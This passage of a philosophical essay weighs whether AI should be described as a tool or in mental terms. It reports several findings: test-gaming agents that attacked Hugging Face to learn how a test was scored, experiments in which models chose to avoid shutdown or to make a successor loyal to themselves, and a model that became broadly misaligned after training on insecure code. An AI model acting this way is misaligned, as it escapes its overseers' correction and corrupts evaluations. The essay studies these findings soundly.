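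Andrews and Huss (2014) argue that research on animals has a similar problem in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, the article that gave anthropectomy its name. Psychologists usually start from the hypothesis that an animal lacks a trait and look for evidence against it. If they find none, they should leave the question open, but some conclude that the animal lacks the trait. Scientists tend to regard a false negative as the safer error, on the grounds that a researcher who fails to find something has claimed nothing. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss reply that denying a trait is also a claim, and that a false denial is no better than a false attribution. They propose calling such a false denial a "Type-IIA error".

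Sceptics about AI can reply that machines warrant some extra suspicion compared with animals. The ethologist Frans de Waal argues that when apes behave like us, they probably think in similar ways because we share a common ancestry. Language models have no such ancestry. When a model solves a famous puzzle, the solution may also have been in its training text. A model's successes therefore deserve more scrutiny than a person's. But this does not make its failures any more informative, so sceptics still apply an unjustified double standard when they treat a failure as proof.

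It is also possible to go too far in excusing a model's failures. Webb and colleagues found that models could solve letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO should become if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly without a software tool. That may be right, but if we excuse every failure, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. Researchers can test this excuse by giving the model a tool that counts.

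The difference between ability and performance may not matter to someone who wants to delegate a task. A lender, for example, needs to know whether the chatbot gets its sums right in the conditions where staff will use it. The difference matters much more to someone testing whether a model could do something dangerous. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which a model did better on hard mathematics and science problems when it could write a longer chain of thought. A tester who allowed only a short chain of thought could wrongly report that the model was incapable, and people would then give it more freedom than they should.

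Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, argues that a research field gains most when some researchers look for similarities to people and others look for differences. Someone who sees a rhesus monkey smile at another might first suppose that it is happy, as a smiling person would be. But the smiling monkey then retreats, which does not fit, and the accepted explanation is that it was signalling submission. The human comparison was wrong, but it produced a guess that observers could check. A company that has to decide this week how much access to give an agent cannot wait for researchers to settle their disputes, but it can ask people with opposite hunches to test the agent.

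### Is "decide" already a mental word?

The decision-engine account may depend on the language it is supposed to replace:

1. In ordinary speech, to decide is to settle a question by thinking about it, and to have a goal or a preference is to want something.
2. The decision-engine account says that AI systems make decisions, and that some of them have goals or preferences.
3. Therefore, the account either attributes thoughts and wants to AI systems after all, or uses these words without a clear meaning.

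A defender can answer that the words also have a technical meaning, just as Weizenbaum used "deciding" for a computation and "choosing" for an act of judgement. Economists have long used "prefer" in a technical sense. When an economist says that a household prefers tea to coffee, she may mean only that it consistently chooses tea when it could have had coffee, and she need not know what anybody in the household feels. Milton Friedman suggested in 1953 that we could predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf deliberately seeks as much sunlight as it can get, which nobody takes to mean that leaves deliberate.

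This "as if" use is clear, but it supports only the conclusions that follow from its definition. If a credit model "prefers" applicants with steady jobs, a manager can infer that it will rank them higher when everything else is equal, but not that it will be reluctant to approve anyone else or that it would listen to an argument. People easily shift from one meaning to the other because the word is the same.

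Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want to prevent this by changing the words. They object to verbs of thought, such as "understand", and to nouns like "reasoning". They also object to verbs of communication, such as "asked" and "lied" when used of exchanges with a chatbot, and to sentences in which the system acts, such as "ChatGPT helps the students". They suggest saying what people use a system to do, and with what input and output. They would ask what a model is "good for" instead of "good at", which suggests that it has skills. They do not discuss "decide", but Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, include deciding among the human actions that people should not ascribe to generative AI.

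Bender and Inie's advice works very well in the Svea Ekonomi case. Following it, we would say that the lender used a score to refuse an applicant, not that its software decided to refuse one. This wording is just as short and makes clear who has to answer for the refusal.

The advice is harder to follow when a system takes many steps that nobody chose in advance. Saying that OpenAI ran software whose outputs led to an attack on Hugging Face leaves out what a security team most needs to know, which is how the software's actions would have changed if someone had blocked one route. "The agents had the goal of learning how the test was scored" conveys this in one sentence, and people can check it by changing what the agents' actions achieve, as Kenton and colleagues proposed. Without the word "goal", we would have to list the agents' likely response to each obstacle separately.

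Even strict sceptics find human terms hard to avoid. Andrews and Huss point out that the researchers who warn most strongly against using them for animals write about animals' goals, desires, fears and sometimes beliefs in their own papers. Bender and Inie also say that human terms promote misplaced trust, but Inie and her colleagues had tested the effect of wording in 2024 and found almost no average difference. The better argument for avoiding human terms is that doing so keeps people's actions in view.

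So the objection fails against an account that defines "decide" as selecting an output by calculation and keeps to that meaning, but it succeeds against anyone who calls a system an agent and then insists that it has no goals in any sense. It also shows that the distinction between a decision engine and a very simple mind depends partly on definitions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call belief and desire "metaphysically undemanding", because some philosophers think that anything whose behaviour fits the right pattern has them. A chess computer has beliefs on this broad definition, but not on a narrower one that requires a belief to cause discomfort when the evidence goes against it, as human beliefs usually do. A defender of the non-human account can consistently accept the broad definition, as long as she claims only that AI systems lack beliefs and aims like a person's.

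### What people write about AI becomes training data

One objection to the non-human account is that describing AI as an indifferent machine could help to make it one. Language models learn partly from what people have written about AI. If a model's training text says that AI systems deceive their makers, the model may learn to continue text about an AI assistant by portraying the assistant as deceptive, as the persona selection model would predict.

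In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on the effect of such text. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, along with documents about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the remaining two, they added about 1% of artificial documents to the ordinary text, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Other models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

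The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

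| What the training text said about AI | Bad choices in scenarios that the documents covered | Bad choices in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence how a model answers. The discussion of AI in ordinary web text seems to make the answers somewhat worse, since removing it improved them. Adding documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over to other scenarios, while adding documents about good behaviour had a large effect that did.

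Some of the difference remained after the researchers trained all four models further to be helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given added documents about good behaviour. But the model given extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. Frightening stories about AI therefore do not always make an assistant behave worse, although the researchers did find lasting harm when they added such documents later in training.

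The models only chose between two written answers and were too small for realistic tasks with tools. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. Training on narrow bad examples can also make a model broadly misaligned, as happened to GPT-4o after training on insecure code, and the added documents did not protect against this.

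None of the four versions was trained on extra text that called AI a tool, so the experiment cannot show whether that description makes models better or worse. The nearest comparison is the version trained on very little text about AI. It chose badly more often than the version trained on documents about good behaviour (31% against 9%), which suggests that including good examples works better than leaving out most text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, as a character in a story would. An example could instead describe, in mechanical terms, a system that reaches the same point and halts until an operator approves. Researchers could write each document both ways, keep the action the same, and compare how models trained on each set behave.

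Even if the word "tool" were harmful, developers could do far more about it than journalists or teachers. The artificial documents came to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of training, too many for an ordinary writer's choice of words to be noticeable. Developers can also add such text late. When the researchers added it only in about the last 1% of initial training, the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added it throughout. The objection does not apply to a credit model that learns from payment records.

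### If a system had interests

The remaining objection is moral:

1. If a system can be better or worse off, people have a reason to take its interests into account.
2. People who think of a system as a tool will not look for interests, since nobody asks whether a hammer is suffering.
3. Therefore, if some AI system has interests, describing it as a tool will make people more likely to overlook them.

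The argument is hard to fault within its scope, which does not include a claim that any present system has interests. People have denied that animals feel pain when it was convenient. Andrews and Huss's point about denial applies here too, because calling AI "a tool" can sound cautious even though it is a claim that there are no interests to find.

The reply is that human-like language can also mislead people into giving standing to systems that have no interests. Anil Seth gave this warning about Patel's "civilizations". A chatbot that writes movingly about its fear of being switched off would attract sympathy whether or not it felt anything, and its maker could benefit. Bender and Inie compare attachment to a chatbot with a child's attachment to a plush toy, which we would call a friend only if we added "imaginary". Mistaken sympathy could also harm people if a court gave a system without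 interests a right not to be shut down, because they would lose some control over it and nobody would gain.

How much harm the two mistakes do depends on how people act under the uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system can suffer. A precaution that would prevent the suffering is worth taking if the suffering would be more than 100 times as bad as the burden of the precaution. Letting a chatbot end abusive conversations might pass that test because the burden is very small, while a right not to be shut down might not. Since nobody knows the probability, this arithmetic can rule out little more than very burdensome precautions and very careless neglect.

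Even the Finnish credit score was consistent, so a system can have preferences in the economist's sense without having interests. Interests must depend on something more than the pattern of a system's choices, and philosophers disagree about whether that is experience, wanting in some fuller sense, or both.

A system's own statements do not settle the matter either, because a model trained on human reports of pain could produce similar reports whether or not it had any experience. The reply therefore justifies rejecting human-like language as evidence of interests, but it does not justify assuming that there are none. Researchers could adapt the method that Tice and colleagues used for text about AI by removing descriptions of feelings from a model's training text and testing whether the model still produced them. Such a filter would be hard to build because so much human writing mentions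 feelings.
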